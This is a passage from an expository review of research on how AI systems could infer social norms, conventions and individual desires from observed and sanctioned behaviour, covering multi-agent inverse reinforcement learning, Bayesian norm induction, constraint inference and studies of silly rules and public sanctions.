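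Observing the same people in different groups is a gentler way to get variation. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) simulates agents whose reward is their own intrinsic reward plus the average reward of the others in their group, multiplied by an altruism level that can be positive or negative. An agent that blocks a colleague might enjoy blocking or might dislike the colleague, and a record of one group may not show which. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, observing each agent in two different groups is enough to separate the two motives. In games with 512 states, three players and a pool of four agents, its best method estimated the altruism levels with an error of 0.024, where 1 is the error expected from random guessing. With the same amount of data from a single group, the error was 0.352.

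The method assumes that an agent's attitude to others stays the same whoever they are, and that its intrinsic reward depends only on the situation and its own action. The model can represent caring about other people's welfare but not wanting to match them, unless the modeler counts what the others are doing as part of the situation. Villin and Dimitrakakis say that a modeler can do this, but the modeler still has to think of it.

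### Finding the convention when the payoffs are known

The reverse problem, in which an agent knows the payoffs and has to join a group whose convention it doesn't know, is much easier. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) study it in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*. They give the example of self-driving cars that train together in a simulator. The cars may learn never to hit one another and still drive on the wrong side of the road in the society they enter.

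Agents often learn such games through self-play, training together until their behavior settles into an equilibrium, which is not necessarily the group's. Lerer and Peysakhovich's method adds a second term to the training objective, which rewards an agent for giving high probability to a small set of actions recorded from the group. The set is too small for the agent to learn the group's full behavior by copying, but it can steer training toward the group's equilibrium.

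In their traffic game, ten agents move around a grid. An agent earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 5 for hitting another agent. Twenty runs of ordinary self-play produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right, and agents that moved from one kind of group to the other earned much less. The researchers then trained new agents with both self-play and recorded actions, and put each one among nine drivers who already shared a convention. Twenty recorded actions, two from each of the ten original drivers, were enough to guide an agent to the group's convention. An agent that only imitated the same twenty actions, without self-play, drove badly.

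The driving equation shows why so few observations are enough. If *c* = 4.69 and *t* = 0 are already known, the only stable possibilities are that 99 percent of drivers keep right or that 1 percent do. Seeing one driver on the right favors the first by 99 to 1, and seeing two favors it by 9,801 to 1. Two trips are therefore nearly conclusive about which convention a group follows once *c* and *t* are known, though even a million trips could not separate *c* from *t*.

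The method also worked in a language game. One agent sees which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a second agent, which has to go to that landmark. There are at least 6,840 possible codes (20 × 19 × 18), and pairs that trained separately could not understand each other. Speakers could learn the group's code by imitation alone, since they only have to pair each landmark with a symbol. Listeners also have to navigate. Imitation alone failed badly for them, but the combined method succeeded with relatively few observations.

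In the last experiment, agents played a version of the stag hunt in which both earn 5 for reaching the stag together and an agent earns 1 for reaching a plant alone. Ordinary self-play never produced joint hunting, but the new method often did when it had a moderate number of recorded actions from agents that hunt. Lerer and Peysakhovich call this learning a convention because they use the word for any one of several equilibria in a coordination game. Joint hunting earns much more than reaching a plant alone, though, so choosing it isn't arbitrary in the way that choosing which side of the road to drive on is.

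These were all simulations with artificial partners, and the researchers say success depends on the game. Still, the traffic experiment is the best support for the whole-game view. The agent ends up driving on the correct side without coming to prefer it, because its reward function has no term for which side it drives on. But the researchers wrote that reward function, and a system that learns human values from behavior doesn't start with one.

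### Where the game comes from

The main objection to the whole-game view is that someone must know the correct game in advance. Driving is an easy case because everybody knows that oncoming cars matter, so the modeler includes *c*. The payoffs in etiquette are not given in advance. An employee who bows to senior colleagues might respond to how many others bow, whether the senior colleague reads a bow as respect, the offense that not bowing would cause, or who else is in the room. If the modeler leaves out the factor that matters, the system will assign its value to something else, as the one-person model did.

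Including everything in the model is also impractical. If 30 colleagues can each bow or not bow, a table listing one employee's payoff for every combination has more than a billion entries. Modelers shrink such tables by assuming, for example, that only the share of people who bow matters, but any such assumption can be wrong. Freihaut and Ramponi also cite a 2015 result by Kuleshov and Schrijvers that inferring payoffs is NP-hard when the structure of the game is unknown. This means that probably no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case, though particular games may be much easier.

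Defenders of the view can reply that every method needs some assumption of this kind, including IRL for one person. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), an analyst can add a bonus for arriving in a situation and take it back, adjusted for delay, on leaving, without changing the person's best choices. The one-person model of the drivers also made an unstated assumption about the game, that *c* was 0.

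The reply works well as a defense against the one-person model, which is only a special case of the larger one. The larger model can be an improvement even when it rules out few possible preferences. In the berry-field simulation by Köster and colleagues, a learner that knew how berries ripen would see that no agent gained by planting red alone. It would conclude that the agents eating yellow might prefer any color. That conclusion is vague but true, while the one-person model's conclusion is false.

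The reply does less to show that a model of the whole game is enough. In the driving case, identifying the right answer relied on a second town and the belief that its drivers were like those in the first, and neither came from the game model.

Even a well-chosen equation can leave out a difference that matters. The 4.69 that a driver gains by matching may come entirely from avoiding a collision, or partly from avoiding angry drivers and police fines. The model combines these penalties for a mismatch into one number, and traffic logs from any number of towns would show only the total. But if the police stopped issuing fines, a driver who mainly feared the fine might behave differently, while one who mainly feared a collision would not.

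## The view that norms should be inferred separately from desires

The whole-game model of driving combined fines and collisions into one penalty, although only fines depend on a rule. Some researchers therefore argue that a system that learns from behavior should have separate variables for social norms, which are constraints shared by a whole group, and desires, which vary from person to person. Every action the system observes then changes both estimates. It estimates what a person wants mainly from that person's own behavior, and what the group requires from everyone's.

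Inferring norms separately from desires handles the drivers better than the one-person model did. The system can infer a rule to keep right in the American town and a rule to keep left in the British one, and attribute the same desires to drivers in both, such as getting home quickly and unhurt. If a driver moves from one country to the other, the system predicts that she will change sides. If a government switches the whole country to the left, the system counts no permanent loss, because no one wanted to be on the right for its own sake.

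The rule variable records that a group follows a rule, but not whether a different rule would have worked as well, so it doesn't distinguish a pure convention from a norm against theft. People who hold this view mostly accept this limitation because their main concern is to keep rules out of the estimate of what people want.

### Why norms may be easier to learn than values

Some AI safety researchers argue that norms are a better target for learning than values. They first point out that people already learn norms successfully. Children learn not to litter or take other people's things, and adults who move abroad soon work out how to greet a stranger. By contrast, nobody has a good definition of human values, and people often don't know their own.

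The argument also rests on the form of norms, most of which are prohibitions. A family that hires a cleaner doesn't need a contract that forbids smashing the vases, because both sides rely on an unwritten rule against it. According to the argument, ordinary research will keep making AI systems better at carrying out tasks, and the disasters will come from systems that don't know what to avoid.

Norms also leave most choices open. A rule against walking on the grass excludes some routes and allows any of the others, without ranking them. By contrast, a system that maximizes a reward function looks for the single best course of action, and a small error in the function can make the course it picks a terrible one.

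Finally, norms belong to groups. A system that learned every individual's values would have to combine them when they conflict, but a group with a norm has already settled the conflict. Learning norms also helps with conventions. For example, a system that learns a group's rule about which side of the road to use will drive on the correct side without working out how the wish for safety led to the rule.

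Each part of the argument has exceptions. Some norms require action, such as helping an injured person in the street. A robot that applied the rule against entering private property literally would leave someone in a burning apartment. Norms also change, and a large group may hold several conflicting ones. A capable system with its own goal might look for a plan that breaks no rule but does what a rule was meant to prevent. The argument's proponents claim only that following norms may be enough to avoid catastrophe while people stay in charge, not that it would give a system human values.

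### What people infer from a returned tray

People may already separate norms from desires when they watch one another. Tan and Ong (2019) tested this idea in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*. They imagine a visitor to a cafeteria in a foreign country who sees someone carry a tray across the room to a return station. The diner may like returning trays, or there may be a norm of returning them. If a second diner leaves a tray behind and a third scolds her, the visitor learns more about both possibilities.

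Their model has two people. An actor can comply with a possible norm or not. If the actor doesn't comply, a judge who has seen it can object or keep quiet. The norm either exists or doesn't, and each person either wants the outcome or doesn't. Tan and Ong compared three accounts of how these causes fit together:

- In the fully connected model, a norm changes what people want, and norms and desires both affect what they do. A person may come to want tidy restaurants because of the norm, and may also comply when she doesn't want to.
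- In the joint effect model, norms and desires both affect actions, but desires don't depend on norms. This corresponds to Kant's distinction between duty and inclination.
- In the desire mediation model, a norm affects actions only by changing desires. This corresponds to Hume's claim that only desires move people to act.

They also tried one model with desires but no norm, and another with a norm but no desires.

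The researchers recruited 200 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read two stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table. Casey sees this and can ask Bailey to return the tray. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper on a city street. Darcy sees this and can ask Avery to pick it up.

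For each story, participants answered one of five randomly assigned sets of questions. Four sets asked for the models' inputs, such as how likely Bailey is to want to return the tray if a norm exists, or how likely Casey is to object if Casey doesn't mind the mess. The fifth asked people to infer from what Bailey and Casey did whether the norm exists and what the two of them want. The models used answers to the first four sets to predict answers to the fifth, which came from about 50 people per story. The table lists the correlation between the predictions and those answers, where 1 would be a perfect match.

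| Model | Tray | Litter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 | 0.939 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 | 0.931 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 | 0.905 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 | 0.858 |
| Norm only | 0.384 | 0.461 | 0.423 |

The fully connected model has the highest average, and Tan and Ong favor it, partly because of the answers to the first four sets. Participants thought Bailey was more likely to want to return the tray if a norm existed, which counts against the joint effect model. They also thought a norm made compliance more likely even when they took Bailey's desire as given, which counts against desire mediation.

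The tray story fits this conclusion poorly. Desire mediation did best there, and the model without a norm tied with the fully connected one at 0.944. The litter story separates the models better, perhaps because a prohibition tends to conflict with what people want. When Avery drops the paper, the desire mediation model attributes this to Avery's wish to be rid of it, and its confidence in the norm stays higher than the participants'.

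In both stories, participants combined evidence from the two people. They thought the norm was less likely to exist after seeing someone break it, and more likely again after the other person objected.

Many participants were sure that the norms existed before they read what anyone did. Tan and Ong say this made it hard to see whether watching someone comply makes people more confident that a norm exists, and they suggest repeating the experiment in a setting where participants don't already know the norms. They also set aside plain regularities in behavior, which they think people can learn directly by observing. The experiment supports the claim that people think of norms and desires as separate causes, but it didn't test whether people can discover an unfamiliar norm or distinguish one from a convention.

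### A game with rules added

Tan went on to build artificial agents that learn norms in this way. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, start from a Markov game, a model in which several agents act at each step, their actions together change the situation, and each agent collects its own rewards. They add a set of rules, each of which classifies an agent's past behavior as compliant or not. Each agent has a degree of belief in every possible rule, and its total reward is

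own reward − the sum, over all rules it breaks, of P(rule) × the cost of breaking it.

Here P(rule) is the agent's belief that the others follow the rule. The result is a norm-augmented Markov game. The first term represents desires and the second represents norms.

In Oldenburg and Tan's simulated world, agents eat apples that grow back faster when more apples are left nearby. A river becomes polluted over time, which slows regrowth unless someone cleans it. Each agent has a marked territory, and some agents are cleaners or farmers. Oldenburg and Tan wrote 68 candidate rules for this world. Some are prohibitions, such as not picking apples in another agent's territory, and others are obligations, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river when more than 30 percent of it is dirty.

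A learner works out how an agent that wants apples would act if a given rule were in force, compares this with what the agent did, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

P(rule | action) ∝ P(action | rule) × P(rule).

Suppose the learner initially gives a 5 percent chance to a rule against picking a neighbor's apples. It then sees an agent walk past ripe apples in a neighbor's territory. An agent would leave them 40 percent of the time without the rule and 95 percent of the time with it, so the observation multiplies the odds on the rule by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. Seven such observations raise the learner's belief above 95 percent, the level at which Oldenburg and Tan count a rule as learned. If an agent takes the apples, the odds fall by a factor of 12 (0.60/0.05), which cancels about three of those observations.

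The learner never observes a punishment. It infers the norm from agents passing up apples, which it can do only because it already has the information that agents want apples.

The researchers put one learner among three experienced agents that followed five rules. It learned most of them within 300 steps, while methods that learn by trial and error from sanctions can need millions. It did badly on the rule that the farmer must pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, which the learner took as evidence that there was no such rule. After 300 steps, it was only about 40 percent confident in the rule.

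The learner also accepted many rules that nobody was following. At the end of these runs, it had found 83 percent of the rules in force (a recall of 0.83), but only 32 percent of the rules it accepted were in force (a precision of 0.32). Precision fell with more observation, from 0.47 a quarter of the way through. When only one rule was in force, precision at the end was 0.06.

Oldenburg and Tan call this "over-learning" and found two causes. First, some candidate rules overlapped, and the learner updated its belief in each rule as if it were the only one, so evidence for one rule also counted as evidence for the rules that overlapped with it. Second, agents sometimes complied with a rule by accident. Some learners concluded that agents must not move when more than 55 percent of the river is dirty. Nobody had moved in that situation, but only because the cleaner kept the river from getting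 that dirty.

The accidental rules are close to the error that this section's view is meant to prevent. A one-person learner records a regularity as a preference and this learner records it as a rule, so neither allows for patterns that arise for other reasons.

The researchers then tested whether rules last when the population changes. Six agents of staggered ages each lived for a fixed number of steps. Three experienced agents supplied the rules at the start. When an agent died, a newcomer with almost no belief in any rule replaced it. Each run covered three generational cycles. The prohibition against picking apples where few were left survived even when agents lived only 50 steps, but the group forgot all its obligations even when agents lived 600 steps.

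Two things made the obligations hard to pass on. Only cleaners' behavior gives evidence of a rule for cleaners, so a young cleaner had one older cleaner to learn from. Agents also chose again every 10 steps which uncertain rules to obey, so they often abandoned tasks such as cleaning the river halfway through, leaving the next generation less to observe.

In a final experiment, three learners started with no rules. Each tried out rules it thought possible, the others took its behavior as evidence, and they converged on a shared set without any punishment. Many of these were silly rules that benefited nobody. The agents had a built-in aversion to breaking rules they believed in, so a rule that began as a wrong guess became a real pattern of behavior once enough of them had guessed it. A population of AI systems that learned norms from one another might do the same, though three agents in a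 simulated orchard are weak evidence for that.

### Inferring rules from what people avoid

Other methods also look for rules in the difference between what people do and what they could have done. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, assume that everyone draws on the same library of plans. Their algorithm takes a sequence of observed actions, identifies the goal, and generates the other plans that would have reached it. If travelers from Aberdeen to Paris could change in London but never do, the algorithm treats passing through London as possibly prohibited. It treats any step that every successful traveler takes as possibly obligatory.

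In the basic version, a single violation removes a real norm from the list. A second version counts the cases for and against each candidate norm and keeps those whose ratio passes a threshold. The method works where everyone obeys the norms, whereas a learner that relies on visible punishments would have nothing to learn from.

Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that the list of candidates may include informal conventions as well as enforced norms. Agents may follow these conventions because they have no alternative, or because the conventional choice is worth more to them. In the second case they are acting on a preference, so the list mixes norms, conventions and preferences.

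Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is the counterpart of IRL for rules, inferring which states or actions are off limits from the behavior of people who avoid them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the reward function as given and look for the constraint that makes the observed behavior most likely. The best constraint excludes as much as possible of the behavior expected under the reward function, without excluding any observed behavior.

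Suppose that people in a hurry cross a lawn 80 percent of the time when nothing stops them, and that ten people in a hurry all go around it. The chance of this is 0.2 to the tenth power without a rule and 1 with a rule against walking on the grass, so the rule makes this behavior almost ten million times as likely. But the 80 percent figure depends on knowing how much people want to save time and how little they mind walking on grass. If all ten disliked wet shoes, they would have gone around even without a rule.

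*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains why the field usually assumes that the reward is known. Different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same behavior, so a method that tried to learn both could not choose among them. A constraint can also hide how strong a desire is. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of an agent with two actions that may take the second at most three quarters of the time. Under the choice rule used for the drivers, an agent with no limit that takes the second action exactly three quarters of the time must value it ln 3, or about 1.1, more than the first. An agent held back by the limit would behave the same way whether it valued the second action 1.1 more or 100 more. Even an observer who knows the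 limit exactly learns only that the agent values the second action at least ln 3 more than the first.

Scobee and Sastry also show one way to learn the reward without assuming it. They recorded people walking through an empty space, learned a reward function from the recordings, and used it to detect an obstacle from how people walked later. The equivalent for a norm would be a record of what people did before the norm existed, or in a place without it. No such record exists for most customs. Even where one does, people who grow up with a custom may come to want different things from people who don't, as the last section noted.

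Varied behavior also helps separate norms from desires. A rule such as a speed limit applies to vehicles of every kind, so a system should be able to learn it from one agent and apply it to another. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested this by learning constraints from a simulated walking robot and transferring them to a robot of a different shape and to a copy of the first with two legs disabled. Two simpler comparison methods never broke a constraint after the transfer, but they earned less reward than a robot that ignored the constraints.

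These methods are often too cautious. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that a learner that watches one task tends to forbid everything the person didn't do. In their kitchen example, nobody should break a plate, whether they are making toast or doing the dishes. Watching several tasks narrows the constraint, because each task shows that some actions absent from the others are allowed.

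To identify a constraint exactly, Kim and colleagues need as many distinct experts as there are pairs of a situation and an action, and each expert must give up some reward because of the constraint. A world with 100 positions and four moves would need 400 experts. They consider this unrealistic, and guarantee only that the learner will do at least as well at the task as the expert while being nearly as safe. That is enough for a kitchen robot, which can avoid breaking plates without knowing whether its owner has a rule against it or just likes the plates.

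A learned constraint may also reflect the circumstances in which people acted. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), methods of this kind recover roughly the set of states from which a failure has become unavoidable, rather than the failures themselves. For example, a careful truck driver never comes within 50 meters of a stopped car at high speed, because the truck couldn't stop in time. A system that learned from truck drivers would also forbid a car with much better brakes from getting that close at that speed. The paper suggests learning a constraint from each of several kinds of vehicle and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid.

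Some researchers try to learn the reward and the constraint together. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) splits a person's total reward into a part that belongs to the current task and a residual that doesn't depend on the task, and treats the residual as the constraint. This method seems unable to separate a rule from a taste that someone brings to every task. A cook who hates mess keeps the counter clean whatever she is making, so the method would treat her dislike of mess as a constraint.

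### When everyone shares the taste

Learning from several people solves one version of this problem, since a taste peculiar to one cook will not show up in the others. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a review of methods for identifying norms, suggests that agents could use Bayesian updating on past observations to distinguish a society's norms from an individual's. But learning from several people cannot separate a norm from a desire they all share.

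Suppose ten diners all return their trays. If a norm makes each of them 95 percent likely to do so, the chance that all ten do is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. If there is no norm and each diner's own taste makes them 50 percent likely to return the tray, the chance is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.001. The observed behavior is therefore about 613 times as likely under the first explanation as under the second.

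The strength of this evidence depends on the figure of 50 percent. A learner with no idea how common tidiness is might treat every share from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. The chance that taste alone produces ten returned trays is then 1 in 11, and the record favors the norm by only 6.6 to 1. If nearly everyone in the town likes returning trays, so that taste alone makes each diner 95 percent likely to do it, the record favors neither explanation.

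| Explanation | Chance of ten returned trays | How strongly the record favors the norm |
|---|---|---|
| A norm, 95% compliance | 0.60 | – |
| Separate tastes, 50% each | 0.001 | 613 to 1 |
| Tastes of unknown frequency | 0.091 | 6.6 to 1 |
| A shared taste, 95% each | 0.60 | 1 to 1 |

Observing more diners only widens the gap between the first two rows. With a hundred returned trays, the odds against separate tastes at 50 percent pass 10^27 to 1, while the odds between the norm and the shared taste are still 1 to 1. If the learner began by thinking the norm, the shared taste and separate tastes at 50 percent equally likely, ten diners would make it more than 99.9 percent sure that the cause is something the diners share, but would not help it tell whether they share a rule or a liking.

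Now an eleventh diner leaves her tray on the table. This is 5 percent likely under both the norm and the shared taste, so it doesn't help tell them apart either. Another diner then asks her to take it back. If such a rebuke is four times as likely when there is a norm, a learner that thought the two equally likely now gives the norm 80 percent. The rebuke isn't conclusive, because someone who hates mess might object too. Tan and Ong allow for this in their models, where the judge's desires affect whether the judge objects. Even so, the rebuke shifts the odds more than any number of returned trays, which is why other researchers look to enforcement for evidence.

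Defenders of separate variables can reply that the shared taste was never plausible, since carrying a tray across a room is a chore and hardly anyone would expect a whole town to enjoy it. If a learner starts out considering the norm 50 times as likely as the shared taste, it will still do so after seeing ten diners, and it will be right to bet on the norm. People probably reason about trays this way. But the 50 to 1 ratio comes from knowing what people tend to like, which is what the learner was supposed to find out from behavior.

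The other methods also rely on someone supplying the agents' desires so that they can infer the rules. The learner in the orchard is told that agents want apples, the algorithm for travelers assumes a shared idea of the natural rewards, and constraint inference takes the reward function as given. Supplying the desires is reasonable for apples and travel times, which are easy to describe, but much less so for dress, food or gestures of respect, where a group's rules and its members' preferences develop together.

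Without that knowledge, a learner that attributes all shared behavior to norms will make the opposite mistake from the one-person model. If it expects tastes to vary and knows nothing about the cold, it will see people wearing coats in a Pittsburgh winter and infer that a rule requires them. It would then expect people to keep their coats on in a mild spell and to object to anyone who took theirs off.

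The mistake could be more serious for things that matter more than coats. Almost everybody wants not to be hurt, so a system that expected desires to differ from person to person might mistake this desire for a local rule against hurting people. The system would act well while the rule held, but it would assume that a group could drop or replace the rule with little harm, as a group can with a rule about which side of the road to drive on.

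## The view that enforcement reveals what a group requires

In the cafeteria example, one rebuke was better evidence of a norm than any number of returned trays. Gillian Hadfield, an economist who taught law for decades, bases an account of norms on this kind of evidence in the talk *Alignment is social* (2025). Hadfield describes a norm as a group's shared classification of actions into acceptable and unacceptable. The classification lasts because members punish unacceptable actions, even those that did them no harm.

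Hadfield argues that developers make a mistake when they try to learn values by asking individuals which of two answers is better and training a model on the replies. In her view, the group's classification shapes what individuals think, and it can change quickly, as the rules about wearing masks did during the COVID-19 pandemic. A system that had learned a fixed list of norms would soon be out of date. She wants systems to have normative competence, the ability to work out from interaction which behavior a group enforces and to act on it. She thinks people already have this ability and could use it in any human community.

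She advises watching what people punish. Many models of norms include only whether people comply, she says, although punishment is what sustains a norm. A learner that follows this advice can treat any rule the group enforces as worth learning, however arbitrary its content.

### The Awá arrows

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, imagine an AI system that has to learn arrow-making by watching the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, and keep finished arrows warm in smoke unless they are storing them in the rafters. They also make far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips in one season, ethnographers counted 402 arrows, of which the men used nine, and the men shot most of the game with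 a shotgun.

An IRL system that assumed the arrows were for hunting might keep the steps that make an arrow fly straight and drop the rest. Smoking the shaft may harden it, but smoking the feathers seems to do nothing, and a cold arrow works as well as a warm one. The system's arrows would kill game just as well but break Awá rules. The Awá associate bright feathers with the world of spirits and ancestors, and only women use them, to make ornaments that men wear in rituals. One man makes his arrows 2.3 meters long, instead of the usual 1.4 to 1.7, and decorates them with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialize with the rest of the village.

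The arrow-making system discards a shared practice as useless, whereas the one-person model of the drivers recorded one as a preference. Both errors occur because neither system has a variable for how other people respond to someone who does things differently. Which error a system makes depends on what its reward function can include. If the arrow-making system's reward function could assign a value to feather color, the system would infer that Awá men like dark feathers.

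The example rests on only one man who broke the rule, and his case is ambiguous. The ethnographers describe his odd arrows as a further sign that he has drifted away from Awá life, so the village may avoid him for other reasons and mock the arrows because they are his. A learner would need to see how the Awá treat several people who break the rule.

### Why a group might enforce silly rules

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule important if one person's compliance directly benefits someone else. Speed limits are important because obeying them makes other drivers less likely to have an accident. A rule that people must cover their heads in public is silly, because compliance brings nobody else a direct benefit. These labels don't depend on how the group sees the rule, and a silly rule may mean a great deal to its members.

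Enforcing silly rules takes effort, so it is puzzling that groups do it. The researchers' explanation is that silly rules let members find out whether the group still enforces its rules in general. Their model has two types of members, punishers and non-punishers, and each round goes as follows:

1. Each member decides whether to stay in the group or leave for a payoff of 0.
2. Those who stay meet in random pairs, and chance determines which rule governs each meeting.
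3. Punishers pay a small cost, *c*, to signal that they will punish a violation.
4. Chance makes one member of the pair the potential victim and the other the bystander.
5. An outsider, called the scofflaw, obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.
6. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the scofflaw obeys and loses 1 when he doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing.

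Leaving aside the cost of signaling, membership is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. Members don't know this share, but they learn one more person's type at every meeting. A member who has counted α punishers and β non-punishers, including the starting counts that represent her prior beliefs, estimates the share as α/(α + β).

The density of silly rules, *d*, is the probability that a meeting involves one. Meetings that involve silly rules are in addition to the important ones, so a member of a group with a density of 0.9 has ten meetings in the time that a member of a group without silly rules has one. She sees ten bystanders instead of one and has the same amount at stake.

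If signaling doesn't reduce a member's payoff, neither do these extra observations. The researchers measure their benefit with the value of perfect information, which is how much more a member could expect to earn if she knew the true share of punishers. They prove that this value falls to zero as *d* approaches 1. The proof considers a member who stays for 1/√(1 − *d*) meetings and then decides for good. At a density of 0.99, she sees 10 bystanders and can expect only 0.1 important meetings. At 0.9999, she sees 100 and can expect 0.01. In the limit, she learns the true share before she has risked anything, so perfect information would add nothing.

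### What the simulations found

When signaling has a cost, the advantage depends on how much members already know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 in which 60 percent of the members were punishers, which made membership worth having. In the baseline, members began with beliefs as if they had seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. At a signaling cost of 0.02, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their size throughout.

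A member is the victim in half of her important meetings and gains an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in those, so each important meeting is worth about 0.1 to her. At the highest density the researchers tried, 0.95, only one meeting in 20 is important, and signaling in all 20 lowers a punisher's payoff by 0.40. Punishers therefore do better to leave, which makes the group worse for everyone else.

To test robustness, the researchers kept 60 percent of members as punishers but weakened members' beliefs to the equivalent of having met 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. The estimate is still 0.6, but a single meeting with a non-punisher lowers it to 0.40, whereas a member with the baseline beliefs would have to meet 11 in a row before her estimate fell below one half. A member who leaves learns nothing more about the group, so she never returns. When signaling reduced members' payoffs only slightly,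 about 75 percent of the groups with a silly-rule density of 0.9 survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilizing.

The researchers then lowered the true share of punishers to 40 percent, so that members would do better to leave. Dense groups collapsed after only a few time steps, while the others took much longer. They call this adaptability, because members of a dense group find out sooner that it no longer protects them. The researchers leave open whether many AI agents ignoring silly rules would harm a human group in the same way as having fewer such rules.

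These results offer a reason for silly rules to exist. They don't show that a newcomer can learn rules by watching sanctions, because every member of a simulated group knows all the rules from the start and learns only how many others will enforce them.

### Agents that have to learn to punish

Agents in that model could punish by making a single ready-made choice. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), agents have to learn how to punish. Eight agents at a time, from a population of 12, move around a grid eating berries of 24 colors. A berry is worth 4 points, but one color is poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, every berry it eats is worth only 1 point. By then it has usually eaten many other berries, so it has trouble learning which one was poisonous.

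Agents can also fire a punishing beam. When it hits, the agent who fired loses 20 points and the target loses 35. In some versions of the game, eating a forbidden berry changes how an agent looks to the others, and whoever hits a marked agent collects the 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The researchers compared populations with no taboo, with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one.

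Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With one, they first learned to hit marked agents, then to avoid the berry that got them marked. Populations with a second, silly taboo ate less poison, and late in training they ate fewer forbidden berries in total, although twice as many berries were forbidden. Some populations with one taboo, but none with two, relapsed into hitting agents that had broken no rule. The researchers' explanation is that a second taboo gives agents more practice at punishing, a skill that carries over to the rule that matters.

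The gain in total points was more limited. Populations with two taboos earned significantly more in the third and fourth tenths of training, but the advantage did not last, perhaps because punishing agents for eating harmless berries is wasteful. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, the journal version published in *PNAS* in 2022, reports that the second taboo improved overall returns.

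Until an agent in this game has connected the poison with its cause, it cannot tell the taboo that protects it from the one that doesn't. Köster and colleagues note a human parallel in some Latin American groups, whose members add a handful of ash to the pot when they prepare maize and generally explain this only as tradition. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a disease that can kill. An AI system that dropped the ash as a useless step, as the arrow-making system dropped the smoke, would make people ill.

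### Learning the rules from public sanctions

In the poisonous-berry game, the program marks rule-breakers, so agents don't have to discover the rules. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) removed the ready-made rules in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Their agents zap one another with a beam, and every agent has access to a record of all the zaps. The record also includes the times when an agent had another within range and didn't zap it, which count as approval. The researchers compare this to car horns, since it is also informative when a driver within earshot doesn't honk. Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a program that predicts from an agent's appearance whether the group would punish it.

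Agents have a built-in motive to punish as the group does. In one game, an agent gains 0.2 reward for zapping someone whom its classifier predicts the group would punish and loses 0.4 for zapping anyone else. This motive is weak compared with the reward for a berry, which is 1 or 2.

That game is a version of the earlier berry field, where berries grow faster when there are more of their color. Sixteen agents share 384 planting sites and three colors. Half of the agents prefer red, half prefer green, and none prefer blue. An agent takes on the color it last planted and tends to turn gray if it eats without planting, so others can see who is contributing and to which color. Over 20 runs, the leading color filled more than half the field on average in groups with the classifier, and these groups earned more than groups without it. The classifier also raised earnings over 10 runs of a second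 game, in which agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up.

Some groups settled on planting blue. If agents happened to plant blue early on and zap those who planted nothing, the classifiers learned to classify planting blue as approved, and the agents then enforced it. A one-person IRL system that watched such a group would infer a preference for blue. A system that learned from the zaps would correctly infer that the group punishes agents for not planting blue, without having to assume that anyone likes blue. The experiment is good evidence that agents can learn an arbitrary rule from sanctions alone, although each agent had to judge behavior by a visible color in a single image.

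Further tests in the pollution game show how much the method depends on the number of sanctions agents can learn from. Agents that learned only from zaps they saw themselves did better than agents with no classifier but worse than agents with the public record. When the researchers kept training the classifiers throughout the experiment, earnings rose early and then fell, so in the main experiments they froze the classifiers partway through. They aren't sure why this was necessary. One possible reason is that once a group has stamped out a behavior, nobody is punished for it, and the classifier stops classifying it as forbidden.

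### Conventions that hardly need enforcing

The same shortage of evidence affects any norm that works well, so a newcomer to a law-abiding town could go a long time without seeing a sanction. In the silly-rules model, nobody ever carries out a punishment, because scofflaws obey whenever they meet a punisher. Members learn from signals instead.

Pure conventions produce even fewer sanctions. Nobody needs to fine a person for saving a report in an obscure file format, because colleagues can't open it and the author uses a common format next time. In the driving equation, a driver who keeps left in the American town gives up 4.60 on each trip. If all of that came from the risk of a collision, people would keep right without any police. Sanctions are most useful where breaking a rule benefits the person who breaks it, as when someone litters or a diner leaves a tray on the table.

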